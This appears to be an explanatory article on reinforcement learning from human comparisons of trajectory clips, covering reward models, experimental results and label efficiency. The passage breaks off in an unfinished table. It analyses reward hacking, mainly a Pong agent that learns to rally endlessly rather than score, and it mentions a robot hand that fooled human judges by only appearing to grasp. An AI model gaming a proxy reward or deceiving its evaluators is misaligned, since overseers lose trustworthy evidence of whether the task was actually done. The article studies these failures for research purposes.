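# Learning from human preferences over trajectory segments in reinforcement learning, and its reward-hacking failures

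## What does it mean to train an agent from comparisons of short clips?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and a programmer usually writes the rule that produces it. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a second program learns the reward from a person's choices instead. The person watches pairs of short video clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. The second program learns a reward that accounts for those choices, and the agent trains on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to video games and simulated robots far more complex than anything agents had previously learned from human feedback. The method's characteristic weakness is that an agent can earn a high learned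 reward and still fail at the task the person had in mind.

### Agents, rewards and returns

In the Atari version of Pong, a table-tennis video game, an agent controls one of the paddles. At each step it receives an observation, which is the last few frames of the screen, and chooses an action, which is to move its paddle up, move it down, or leave it where it is. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from an observation, and it is now usually a neural network. The agent then receives a reward of +1 when the ball passes the opponent's paddle, −1 when it passes the agent's own, and 0 at every other step. A trajectory is a sequence of observations and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. An agent that wins a game 21 to 15 has a return of 6.

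Most algorithms also multiply a reward by a constant factor below one for each step of delay. Christiano and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 for Atari games. At about 15 steps a second, a point the agent wins seven seconds from now counts for a little over a third as much as one it wins immediately.

Training starts from a policy that acts roughly at random. The learning algorithm plays many games and adjusts the network so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. The agent learns the aim of the game only from the reward, so a mistake in the reward tends to become a mistake in the policy.

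### The trouble with writing the reward by hand

Most tasks, unlike Pong, do not come with a score. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A reward for either would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is far from clear how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of joint angles and pixels. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) started from a different obstacle in swarm robotics, where the designer wants a certain behaviour from the whole group but has no obvious reward to give any single robot.

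Even a designer who knows what matters has to express it in numerical rewards. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues cite a medical simulation in which the patient's death carried a reward of −60, a figure they consider largely arbitrary. They also note that in robot football a corner is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to say by how much. Small changes in the relative size of rewards can produce very different behaviour, according to *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* by Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017). The survey also observes that a reward often has to guide the agent as well as define its goal. An agent that acts at random may never do a backflip, and so never receive the reward for one. Designers respond by giving partial credit for steps along the way ("reward shaping"), but the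 agent can collect that credit without finishing the task.

The backflip is a real case. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. Researchers at OpenAI wanted it to flip backwards and spent two hours writing a reward for the purpose. The code appears in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) and amounts to this:

r = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)

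Here b is the torso's backward rotation speed, h is the robot's height, v is the motor effort (the sum of each motor command times the speed of its joint), and s is the robot's backward speed. Fast backward rotation earns the most reward, and it earns more when the robot is high in the air and motor effort is high. Hopper does flip with this formula, but the formula has no term for landing on the foot or moving gracefully.

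The same researchers trained another Hopper from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Nine hundred pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes of footage, so the person saw roughly one per cent of what the agent did. This Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again, and OpenAI judged the hand-written version "a lot less elegant". This is thin evidence, because it sets one formula against one trained policy, and the researchers both made the training comparisons and decided which flip looked better. It does show that people who struggled to write a formula for a good backflip could recognise one, and that their judgments were enough to train an agent.

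### Why compare, when one could demonstrate or score?

An agent can instead learn from demonstrations, by copying them (imitation learning) or by inferring a reward that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning), but both methods need someone who can perform the task. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, note that this is hard with simulated robots that have many joints and bodies unlike ours. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that a robot may have more motors than a simple control panel can accommodate. Judging is less demanding. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, argued that an expert who cannot produce a behaviour may still recognise it, or recognise which of two attempts comes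 closer. An agent that learns from judgements can also outperform its judge, whereas Wirth and colleagues observe that inverse reinforcement learning cannot improve on its original demonstrations because it gets no feedback on new behaviour.

Scoring a behaviour takes less skill than demonstrating it, but the judge has to keep a steady scale. A seven out of ten given in the morning must mean the same in the afternoon, after the judge has watched the agent improve for hours. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent gets better. A judge who compares two clips doesn't need a scale. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the simulated robots, but they published no figures on this.

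A judge could compare single actions or single situations, but she would then have to predict where each would lead. Wirth and colleagues consider trajectories the least demanding to compare because the judge can see how things turned out. However, the algorithm learns only that one trajectory was preferred to another, and it has to work out which moments made the difference. Short clips make this easier because they contain fewer moments, but a clip may end before the judge can see the outcome.

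A clip, or trajectory segment, is a short run of consecutive observations and actions, usually one to two seconds long. A comparison, or label, is a judgement that one of two clips is better or that they are equal. The learned reward, or reward model, is a function fitted to these comparisons that assigns a number to each step of behaviour.

### From key presses to clips

Researchers had been training agents on human judgements for about a decade before 2017, with simpler signals and smaller tasks. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, taught a program to play Tetris from a person's running approval and disapproval. In their 2009 study, nine people trained the program by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The program fitted a model to the key presses and then made whichever move the model rated highest. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, when the strongest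 rival programs cleared almost none, though those rivals went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, which adds up rewards over time, a TAMER agent uses only the immediate rating, so the trainer has to take a move's later consequences into account when rating it.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag replaced key presses with rankings. In their *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), a robot shows a behaviour, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot updates its estimate of what the expert likes and tries again. APRIL (2012) added a method for choosing which behaviour to show next, to make each ranking as useful as possible. Akrour and colleagues tested it on a car that has to rock its way out of a valley and on a simulated cancer patient whose drug dose the agent sets. After about 15 rankings, it matched inverse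 reinforcement learning, which had the advantage of starting with an expert demonstration. The rankings came from a program rather than a human expert, and they covered whole trajectories. Akrour and colleagues noted that an expert might like or dislike a trajectory because of some fragment of it, and left learning from fragments to future work.

In 2012, Wilson and colleagues were already showing pairs of short runs from the same starting point, ten steps long in most of their tasks, and asking which was closer to the desired behaviour. Here too, a program answered in place of the expert. Fürnkranz and colleagues worked on the theory in the same period. A numerical reward puts all trajectories in a single ranking, but their framework allows some pairs to be incomparable, as when one treatment shrinks a tumour further and another is less toxic.

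The 2017 paper applied the same basic scheme on a much larger scale. Akrour's group had earlier worked on systems with up to four degrees of freedom, or on small discrete problems, using hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to control robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to play games from screen images alone, using deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward. Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and had read only a sentence or two about each task. Because they compared short clips, the project could gather about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human effort. The two clips in a pair generally began in different situations, which Wilson and colleagues had avoided. In a survey published at the end of 2017, Wirth and colleagues still wrote that they knew of no algorithm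 that could handle trajectories with different starting points. Christiano's team dealt with this problem partly by telling judges of the Atari games to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and consider only what happened in the clip.

In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) treat the separation between learning the goal and learning the behaviour as the essential feature of the design. This separation also makes the method practical, because an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch, but a reward model can rate every step.

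### Two test beds and a synthetic judge

Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments on seven Atari games, including Pong, and on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which robots such as Hopper learn to run, swim or balance. The method is meant to work without a built-in reward, but these games and tasks all have one, so the researchers could use it to check their results. They hid the reward from the agent, trained the agent on comparisons alone, and then measured how much of the hidden reward it earned. This hidden reward, which is either the game score or the simulator's own measure of success, is called the true reward. A backflip has no true reward in this sense, so the researchers could only watch the videos.

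To hide the reward from the agent, the team blacked out the score on the Atari screens, since a network could have read the reward from it. They also stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or when an episode had ended, because those signals give away part of the goal. On the robot tasks, they removed a penalty for large motor forces, because a person watching a video cannot see forces.

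When the true reward is known, researchers can also replace the human judge with a synthetic oracle, a program that adds up the true reward over each clip (the clip's partial return) and picks the clip with the higher sum. The oracle is instant and free, and fatigue doesn't affect it, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times. It also makes no errors when comparing clips, so it is a poor model of a person but very useful for finding where a failure comes from.

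### Where the chain can break

Training from comparisons passes the goal along a chain:

intended goal → human judgement → learned reward → policy

The judge may prefer the clip that serves the goal less well, for example because she misunderstands the game or misreads the camera angle. OpenAI describes a robot hand that only appeared to be grasping an object. Even when her comparisons are sound, the learned reward may be wrong, especially for behaviour unlike anything in the clips. This caused the method's best-known failure, a Pong agent that rallies endlessly and never tries to win a point. Finally, reinforcement learning may fail to find a policy that earns much of the learned reward. This can happen with any reward, including the true one. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it has little to learn from.

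A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that an agent optimises in place of the intended goal. The hand-written backflip formula is one, and so is a reward model fitted to 900 comparisons.

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward being optimised but fails or harms the intended goal. Wirth and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, so it covers up the dirt.

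Researchers can tell these failures apart by using a synthetic oracle, which rules out misjudged clips as the cause. If the agent then earns a high learned reward but a low true reward, the policy search has successfully optimized a faulty learned reward, which is reward hacking. If both rewards stay low, the policy search is the first thing to check.

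## How do comparisons become a reward function and a trained agent, and how well does it work?

Christiano and colleagues train two neural networks together, a policy and a reward model. The reward model learns from a person's comparisons of clips, the policy learns from the reward model's predicted rewards, and the policy's behavior provides the next clips for the person to compare.

### Three processes side by side

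The work splits into three processes, and none of them waits for another to finish.

1. The agent acts in the game or simulator. The reward model rates every step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of this predicted reward.
2. A selection program cuts clips from the agent's behaviour and sends pairs of them to the judge. She presses one arrow key if the left clip is better and another if the right clip is better. Two more keys stand for "tie" and "can't tell".
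3. A training program adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the judge's answers more accurately. The updated model goes back to the first process, and the agent carries on with the new reward.

The system stores each answer as two numbers: (1, 0) if the first clip is better, (0, 1) if the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. It discards the pairs that the judge could not assess.

A quarter of all comparisons on the robot tasks, and the first 500 on the Atari games, use clips of the untrained policy. In Atari, the reward model is trained for 200 passes over these early labels before the agent starts to learn, because an agent learning from an untrained reward model might adopt a bad policy and never unlearn it.

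The judge's time is scarce, so the selection program tries to find informative pairs. It uses an ensemble of three separately trained reward models. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as the judge will see, has each model predict the winner of each pair, and shows the judge the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the models give the left clip a 90, 50 and 20 per cent chance of winning, her answer will help settle their disagreement, but it will probably add little if all three give it 90 per cent. In some tasks, though, this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

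### One comparison in numbers

The judge's answer tells the system which clip is better but not by how much, while the reward model outputs numbers. The link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of predicted reward over the two clips. The predicted probability that the judge prefers clip 1 is:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

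The probability depends only on the gap between the sums. A gap of zero gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.731, and a gap of 3 gives 0.953. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the rewards in clip 1 add up to 1.2 and those in clip 2 to 0.2. The gap is 1, so P is 0.731. Christiano and colleagues allow for carelessness by assuming the judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time. A random answer favours clip 1 half the time, so the adjusted probability is 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.708.

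The judge picks clip 1. The system measures the model's error with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the judge's answer. Here that is −ln(0.708) = 0.345. If she had picked clip 2, which the model gave a probability of 0.292, the loss would have been 1.231. For a tie, the loss is the average of these two values, which is smallest when the model gives both clips the same sum.

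Training adjusts the network to lower the loss. If R₁ rises from 1.2 to 1.3, the loss falls from 0.345 to 0.321, and lowering R₂ by the same amount has the same effect. Training therefore raises the rewards in the clip the judge preferred and lowers them in the other. The adjustment is larger when the judge's answer is surprising. If the judge had picked clip 2, the adjustment would have been in the opposite direction and about 2.4 times as large.

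The allowance for random answers caps the loss on any one comparison at 3.0, which limits the damage from slips. Without it, a single wrong key press on a pair with a gap of 10 would produce a loss of about 10, and training might distort the model to fit the mistake.

The label applies to the whole clip, so fitting it pushes the reward for every step equally. If a judge prefers a Pong clip because the agent wins a point in the final frames, the fit also raises the reward for the uneventful frames before it. The model can separate the two only over many comparisons, because winning shots keep appearing in preferred clips while uneventful frames appear in both preferred and rejected ones. This method assumes that a judge's preference depends on the sum of rewards over the clip, an assumption that later researchers have disputed.

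### Reasons behind the design

A neural network trained on only a few thousand labels may memorise them (overfitting). Each model in the ensemble therefore trains on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement (bootstrapping), so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. The models' outputs tend to be similar for familiar behaviour and different for unfamiliar behaviour, and the selection program relies on that difference. The program puts the three models' outputs on a common scale and averages them to get the agent's reward.

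The program also holds back about 37 per cent of the labels (a fraction of 1/e) from each model's training as a test set. A penalty on large network weights (ℓ2 regularisation) discourages the model from memorising the training labels. The program adjusts this penalty during training to keep the loss on the held-back labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels. A higher ratio suggests the model is memorising, and a lower one suggests the penalty is too strong.

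The fit depends only on differences between sums, so adding 5 to the reward of every step would leave every prediction unchanged, and the comparisons cannot determine the reward's zero point. The program sets the average reward to zero and the standard deviation to 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 in Atari. The Atari value let the team keep the learning settings that already worked with real game scores.

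The agent's reward changes whenever the reward model updates, and some reinforcement learning algorithms work poorly when that happens. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly from recent experience. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which makes an action more likely when it leads to a better return than a second network predicted. For the robots they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy. They kept the standard settings except for a small TRPO bonus for varied actions, which they adjusted because an agent with a changing reward needs to keep exploring.

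New labels are collected less often as training goes on. In Atari the rate is roughly proportional to 5 million / (T + 5 million), where T is the number of frames so far, so it halves after 5 million frames and falls to a tenth after 45 million. This gives the agent a usable reward early on and leaves labels for the new situations it reaches later. The Atari reward model also trains only on the latest 3,000 labels. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the first 2,500 have dropped out, so the model is fitted to the agent's more recent behavior. A version that collected all its labels at the start performed poorly and produced the Pong agent that rallies endlessly.

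To keep the test fair, the team blacked out the score, the count of enemy ships in the shooting game BeamRider, and the speedometer in Enduro. They also hid the ends of episodes. If an episode stops when the robot falls over, and the rewards are mostly positive, a robot that stays upright collects more of them even if no judge ever favoured standing. The team replaced these endings with a penalty in the hidden true reward, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons. The synthetic oracle likewise counted the end of a game as a penalty in every Atari game except Pong.

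### Results on robots and games

With 700 labels, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robot tasks, although training was less stable. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the oracle's.

The seven Atari games were harder, and people supplied 5,500 labels for each:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to training on the game score.
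- In the submarine game Seaquest and in Qbert, where a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its blocks, agents with synthetic labels eventually came near that level but took longer.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a great deal without ever catching up. The Breakout agent scored about 20, or 50 with enough labels.

Human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because people make mistakes, different contractors judged the same run by different standards, and contractors worked at uneven times, which concentrated their labels on certain stages of the agent's development. The worst result with human labels was in Qbert, where the agent never cleared the first level. Short clips of that game can be confusing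 to judge.

These human results are weaker evidence than the synthetic ones. Each comes from a single training run, whereas the synthetic curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three in Atari. On two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers judged the comparisons.

The team also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. Besides the backflip, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them, although changes in the scenery disrupted this. The researchers again made the comparisons themselves.

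Contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips. In an Atari run with 5,500 labels, the clips cover about 275,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, or about 0.5 per cent. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run with 5,000 labels cost about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage and about $25 for a day of computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring little benefit, because computing already cost nearly as much as labelling. Their estimate applies to tasks that an untrained person can judge in seconds, and would change with expert judges or longer clips.

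### When human judgement improves on the built-in reward

Human comparisons sometimes trained an agent better than the reward that the experimenters had hidden. In Enduro, random driving earns almost no reward, but the judges tended to prefer any clip in which the agent made progress towards passing a car. Their labels let the agent learn from partial progress, and it outperformed the same learning algorithm trained on the actual score.

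Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, is a similar example. The instructions told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and to consider speed only when both robots were upright or neither was. Agents trained on these labels did significantly better than agents trained on the oracle's labels, which followed the simulator's reward. That reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus helped less than the contractors' labels.

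This is reward shaping, which the judges here supply without writing a formula. A learned reward can have a similar effect even without human judges. On the robot tasks, training with 1,400 synthetic labels produced slightly better agents than training with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, so the agent received positive feedback sooner.

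### Frames or clips, comparisons or scores?

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. In one test on the robot tasks, the oracle compared single frames instead of 1.5-second clips. The agents did much worse with the same number of labels, and the team would have needed significantly more comparisons to make up the difference. Comparing clips gives less information per frame than comparing single frames, but more per judgement. When clips are very short, the judge's time depends mostly on the number of judgements, because people need a moment to understand what they are looking at. For longer clips, viewing time grows in proportion to length, and the team chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

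A recent analysis explains why the best length depends on how much the judge can watch. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, train a policy directly on clip comparisons, without a reward model. They assume that a judge values what happens in the clip plus her own rough guess about what will follow. With probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating a policy's value from such clips is at most:

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L × ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

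L is the length of a clip in steps, N is the total number of steps the judge watches, γ is the discount factor, and ν is the largest possible error in her guess about the future. Longer clips increase the first term, because the judge sees fewer of them in the same number of steps, but they reduce the second, because less depends on her guess. Increasing N reduces only the first term, so the best clip length should increase with N. It did in experiments with a simulated judge and the Half-Cheetah robot.

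Another 2017 test replaced comparisons with scores. The oracle reported the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict it. Although a total contains more information than a comparison, comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the totals were hard to fit. In Atari, the team had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removes this difficulty, and neither format was consistently better. The scores came from a program, so the test did not measure how well people could score clips.

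Comparisons can also be worth the extra time they take. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) measured how long people needed for each kind of query, then compared methods by total feedback time. A comparison took longer than a sparse label, another kind of query, but after 20 minutes of feedback the methods that used comparisons performed considerably better.

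### Adding demonstrations

An agent that starts by acting at random may show the judge nothing worth preferring. To address this, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues recorded an expert game tester playing three to nine episodes of each of nine games (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). The agent first learned to imitate the recordings. A judge then labelled which clips of the imitator were better, the reward model trained on those labels, and the agent began reinforcement learning. The system collected more labels after every 100,000 steps, up to 6,800 per run.

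One version also added 1,000 automatic labels to the judge's first 500. It paired clips from the early agent with clips from the expert and marked the expert's clip as better in each pair.

The agent used a form of deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action and learns repeatedly from stored experience. Each time it reused that experience, it recalculated the rewards with the current reward model. The table gives average scores for the version with free labels when a synthetic oracle was the judge. The last column gives scores for a similar agent that received the true game reward at every step.

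| Game | Expert's recordings | Demonstrations and labels | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
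| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent trained on labels did better than the agent trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye, although its labels covered less than one per cent of its experience. It did far worse in Breakout, Hero and Seaquest. The Seaquest result is a side effect of hiding the end of each episode. The submarine has to surface for air, but the penalty for ending a game was small, and the extra shooting time an agent gained by staying underwater more than made up for that penalty.

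Demonstrations mattered most in games that require long exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q*bert, agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outperformed agents trained with 6,800 comparisons alone. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the expert played worse than an agent trained on comparisons alone, which reached 1,600 points.

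The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also made a large difference. With synthetic labels and no demonstrations, the 2017 agent scored 0 in Enduro and about 10,000 in Beamrider. The Q-learning agent with its full set of labels scored 1,600 in Enduro and 3,000 in Beamrider. So a low score after training on comparisons doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model is bad.

Contractors also labelled comparisons for some of the runs. Agents trained on their labels did about as well as agents trained on synthetic labels in most games and better in Beamrider, probably because the contractors' preferences again provided useful shaping. Those trained on human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because the contractors' attempts at shaping backfired. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the human labels were mistakes. The usual assumption that 10 per cent of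 answers are random implies an error rate of only 5 per cent, the low end of that range, because half of random answers are right by chance.

### Getting by with fewer labels

Much of the later research has tried to reduce the number of comparisons. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two main changes to the 2017 method. First, the agent explores on its own before the judge sees any clips, and it is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, so the first clips show varied behaviour. Second, the agent keeps its old experience and recalculates all the rewards in it whenever the reward model changes. The 2017 agents learned mostly from fresh experience, which is slower.

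PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks, using 1,400 synthetic labels. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own true-reward counterpart, even with 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also taught Hopper to backflip from 50 human comparisons, while the earlier agent had needed about 900. A simulated walker could earn the maximum score from a hand-written reward while using only one leg, but after PEBBLE trained it with 200 human comparisons, it walked on two. In all these demonstrations, the human judges were the researchers themselves, who knew exactly what behavior they wanted.

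Most figures on label efficiency come from error-free oracles. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced simulated judges with human weaknesses. One gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, another is less reliable when two clips are close, and another gives the most weight to the end of a clip. Others declare ties or skip pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour. PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method worked fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did badly with judges that could give wrong answers. Ties and skipped pairs did not cause this problem, and on a difficult four-legged walking task they helped more than a perfect oracle that always picked a winner. Results from error-free oracles are therefore likely to overstate how well these methods work with a small number of human labels.

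By 2026, some methods needed only ten comparisons per task, but under easier conditions. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The method selects comparisons to help identify the best policy, and uses no labels to refine rewards for situations that a good policy would avoid. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, ten synthetic labels per task gave an average score of 65, compared with 30 for an earlier method that chose pairs by disagreement between reward models. More labels helped in some tasks. The score for hammering a nail rose from 50 with ten labels to 76 with twenty, then levelled off at about 80.

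The recordings account for part of this success. Yang and colleagues also trained agents with a reward of zero at every step, which gives them no information about the goal. On a pushing task these agents scored 57.5, close to the 59.1 from learned rewards. In a football task, even reversing the true reward gave 44.0, compared with 45.4. The labels clearly mattered on other tasks, such as a sweeping task where agents scored 29.0 with zero rewards and 78.5 with learned rewards. A good score from ten labels is therefore convincing evidence that the labels helped only on tasks where an agent trained without them fails.

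Demonstrations remain useful at this scale. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a standard reward model gave nearly the same reward to every step of a clip, so the agent could learn little about which moments mattered. They gave more weight to the steps that most resembled a single expert demonstration, which came from a trained agent rather than a person. With 200 labels, the average success rate over eight robot-arm tasks was 69 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the standard model.

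Other researchers try to learn more from each question. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) aims comparisons at the parts of a task that a person's earlier teaching left unclear, and explains to the person what to look for. In simulation, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8 per cent when there were few questions. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), judges watch a pair of videos once and compare them on several criteria, including some they write themselves, so each viewing yields several labels. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) takes its first labels from a model that matches images to a written description of the task, and uses the more expensive judge only for selected pairs.

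Evidence from human judges has grown more slowly. The human labels in *CLARIFY* (2025) came from its own researchers. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) recruited five volunteers but showed them each clip's total reward to help with close calls. Some of their labels may therefore reflect the simulator's reward rather than their own judgement, so the study is a weak test of learning from people. It does report that in some pairs most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used a synthetic oracle for all its main experiments. It also suggests that crowd labels may mix several people's preferences, which a single reward model may not capture well.

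OPRIDE reports the largest of these recent human tests. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games, giving at most 750 labels per game, compared with the 5,500 used by the 2017 team. The agents scored 17.8 in Pong, 257 in Breakout and about 13,500 in Q*bert. The 2017 method had struggled in Breakout and Q*bert, but the scores are not directly comparable because the new agents learned from recorded play and did not have to discover good moves for themselves. The four rival methods in the same test scored between 80 and 154 in Breakout, which suggests that OPRIDE's choice of comparisons and handling of uncertain rewards improved results even with human judges.

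## Why did the Pong agent rally endlessly instead of scoring?

In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it and its opponent hit the ball back and forth in the same repeating pattern. This happened when Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, which left the reward model with no labels on the agent's later behaviour. The main reason is probably that an untrained agent loses almost every point, so the reward model was trained on thousands of examples of losing and very few of winning.

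### The experiment

Christiano and colleagues ran this version of their method three times on each Atari game. Each run used about 5,000 labels, all on clips of the untrained policy. The agent then trained on a frozen reward model, one that receives no further labels.

The design rules out several other explanations:

- **Human error.** A synthetic oracle made every comparison, and it always followed the game score.
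- **Too few labels.** When the labels were spread over training, 3,300 were enough to come close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Pong.
- **A weak learning algorithm.** The same algorithm learned to win at Pong when it trained on the real score.
- **A penalty for finishing the game.** An endless rally does postpone the end of a game, and the oracle penalised that in the other Atari games, but not in Pong.

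Retellings that blame human judges or the full method are therefore wrong. The confusion may come partly from the researchers' own blog post, in which Leike and colleagues wrote that the system was prone to reward hacking if human feedback stopped early in training, and gave the Pong rally as their example. The published experiment used no human feedback. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object did fool human judges, but OpenAI describes it as a separate case. In a different Pong failure, an agent trained on human labels drops the ball.

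### What the early clips contain

*Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reports an average Pong score of −20.7 for an agent that plays at random. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the random agent loses about 21 to 0.3 on average, winning roughly one point in 71.

A rough calculation shows how this affects the labels. Suppose a point lasts 50 steps, or a little over three seconds. A clip is 25 steps long, so about half of all clips include the end of a point. If the clips were chosen at random, 5,000 comparisons would break down like this:

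| What the two clips show | Expected number | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No point ends in either clip | 1,250 | Tie |
| The agent loses a point in both | 1,215 | Tie |
| The agent loses a point in one, and no point ends in the other | 2,465 | The clip without the loss |
| The agent wins a point in one and loses a point in the other | 35 | The clip with the win |
| The agent wins a point in one, and no point ends in the other | 35 | The clip with the win |

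These numbers are illustrative. Christiano and colleagues did not publish the real mix, and their program favoured pairs for which the reward models' predictions differed. They reported that ties were fairly common in games where points are rare, though never a large majority.

Only the 35 comparisons in the last row show that winning a point is better than no point being scored. When a win is paired with a loss, a model that has learned only to penalize losses already predicts the right preference. After some labels are held back for testing, each reward model trains on only about 22 of these 35 comparisons.

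Learning about wins would therefore improve the model's predictions very little. If the model treats a win like any uneventful moment, it gives the oracle's answer a 50 per cent chance in those 35 comparisons. Predicting them all correctly would lower its average loss by only about 1 per cent. The agent may have rallied only "sometimes" because some runs' clips happened to include more wins than others.

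### Three policies compared

Suppose the reward model has learned to give −1 when the agent misses the ball and 0 at every other step. Three agents play for the same length of time. The numbers are again invented for illustration.

| Policy | Points won | Balls missed | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 0 | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| Rallying | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winning | 20 | 1 | +19 | −1 |

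The learned reward correctly ranks the losing agent last, so an agent that starts out losing will improve at the real game as it learns to return the ball. But the learned reward ranks the rallying agent above the winning one, because the winner missed a ball and got no credit for its 20 points. Training therefore favours rallying, although the rallying agent's true return is 19 points lower than the winner's.

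Even an agent that won points and never missed would get a learned reward of 0, the same as the rallying agent. The agent would therefore have no reason to attempt a winning shot, and any shot that made the next ball harder to return would increase its risk of missing.

The actual system also shifts the learned reward to average zero. If the agent misses one ball every 50 steps, the average reward is −0.02 per step, and the shift adds 0.02 to every step. Over 1,000 steps, the three learned returns become 0, 20 and 19. The order is the same, but the rallying agent now earns a small positive reward on every step the ball stays in play.

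### A similar reward written by hand

Two years earlier, in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) had trained Pong agents on rewards much like this one. A learning agent controlled each paddle. An agent always received −1 for missing the ball, but its reward for getting the ball past the other agent ranged from +1 to −1 across different versions of the reward. After 50 training rounds of 250,000 steps each, the agents played ten games under each version.

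| Reward for winning a point | Average hits per point | Average frames before serving |
|---|---|---|
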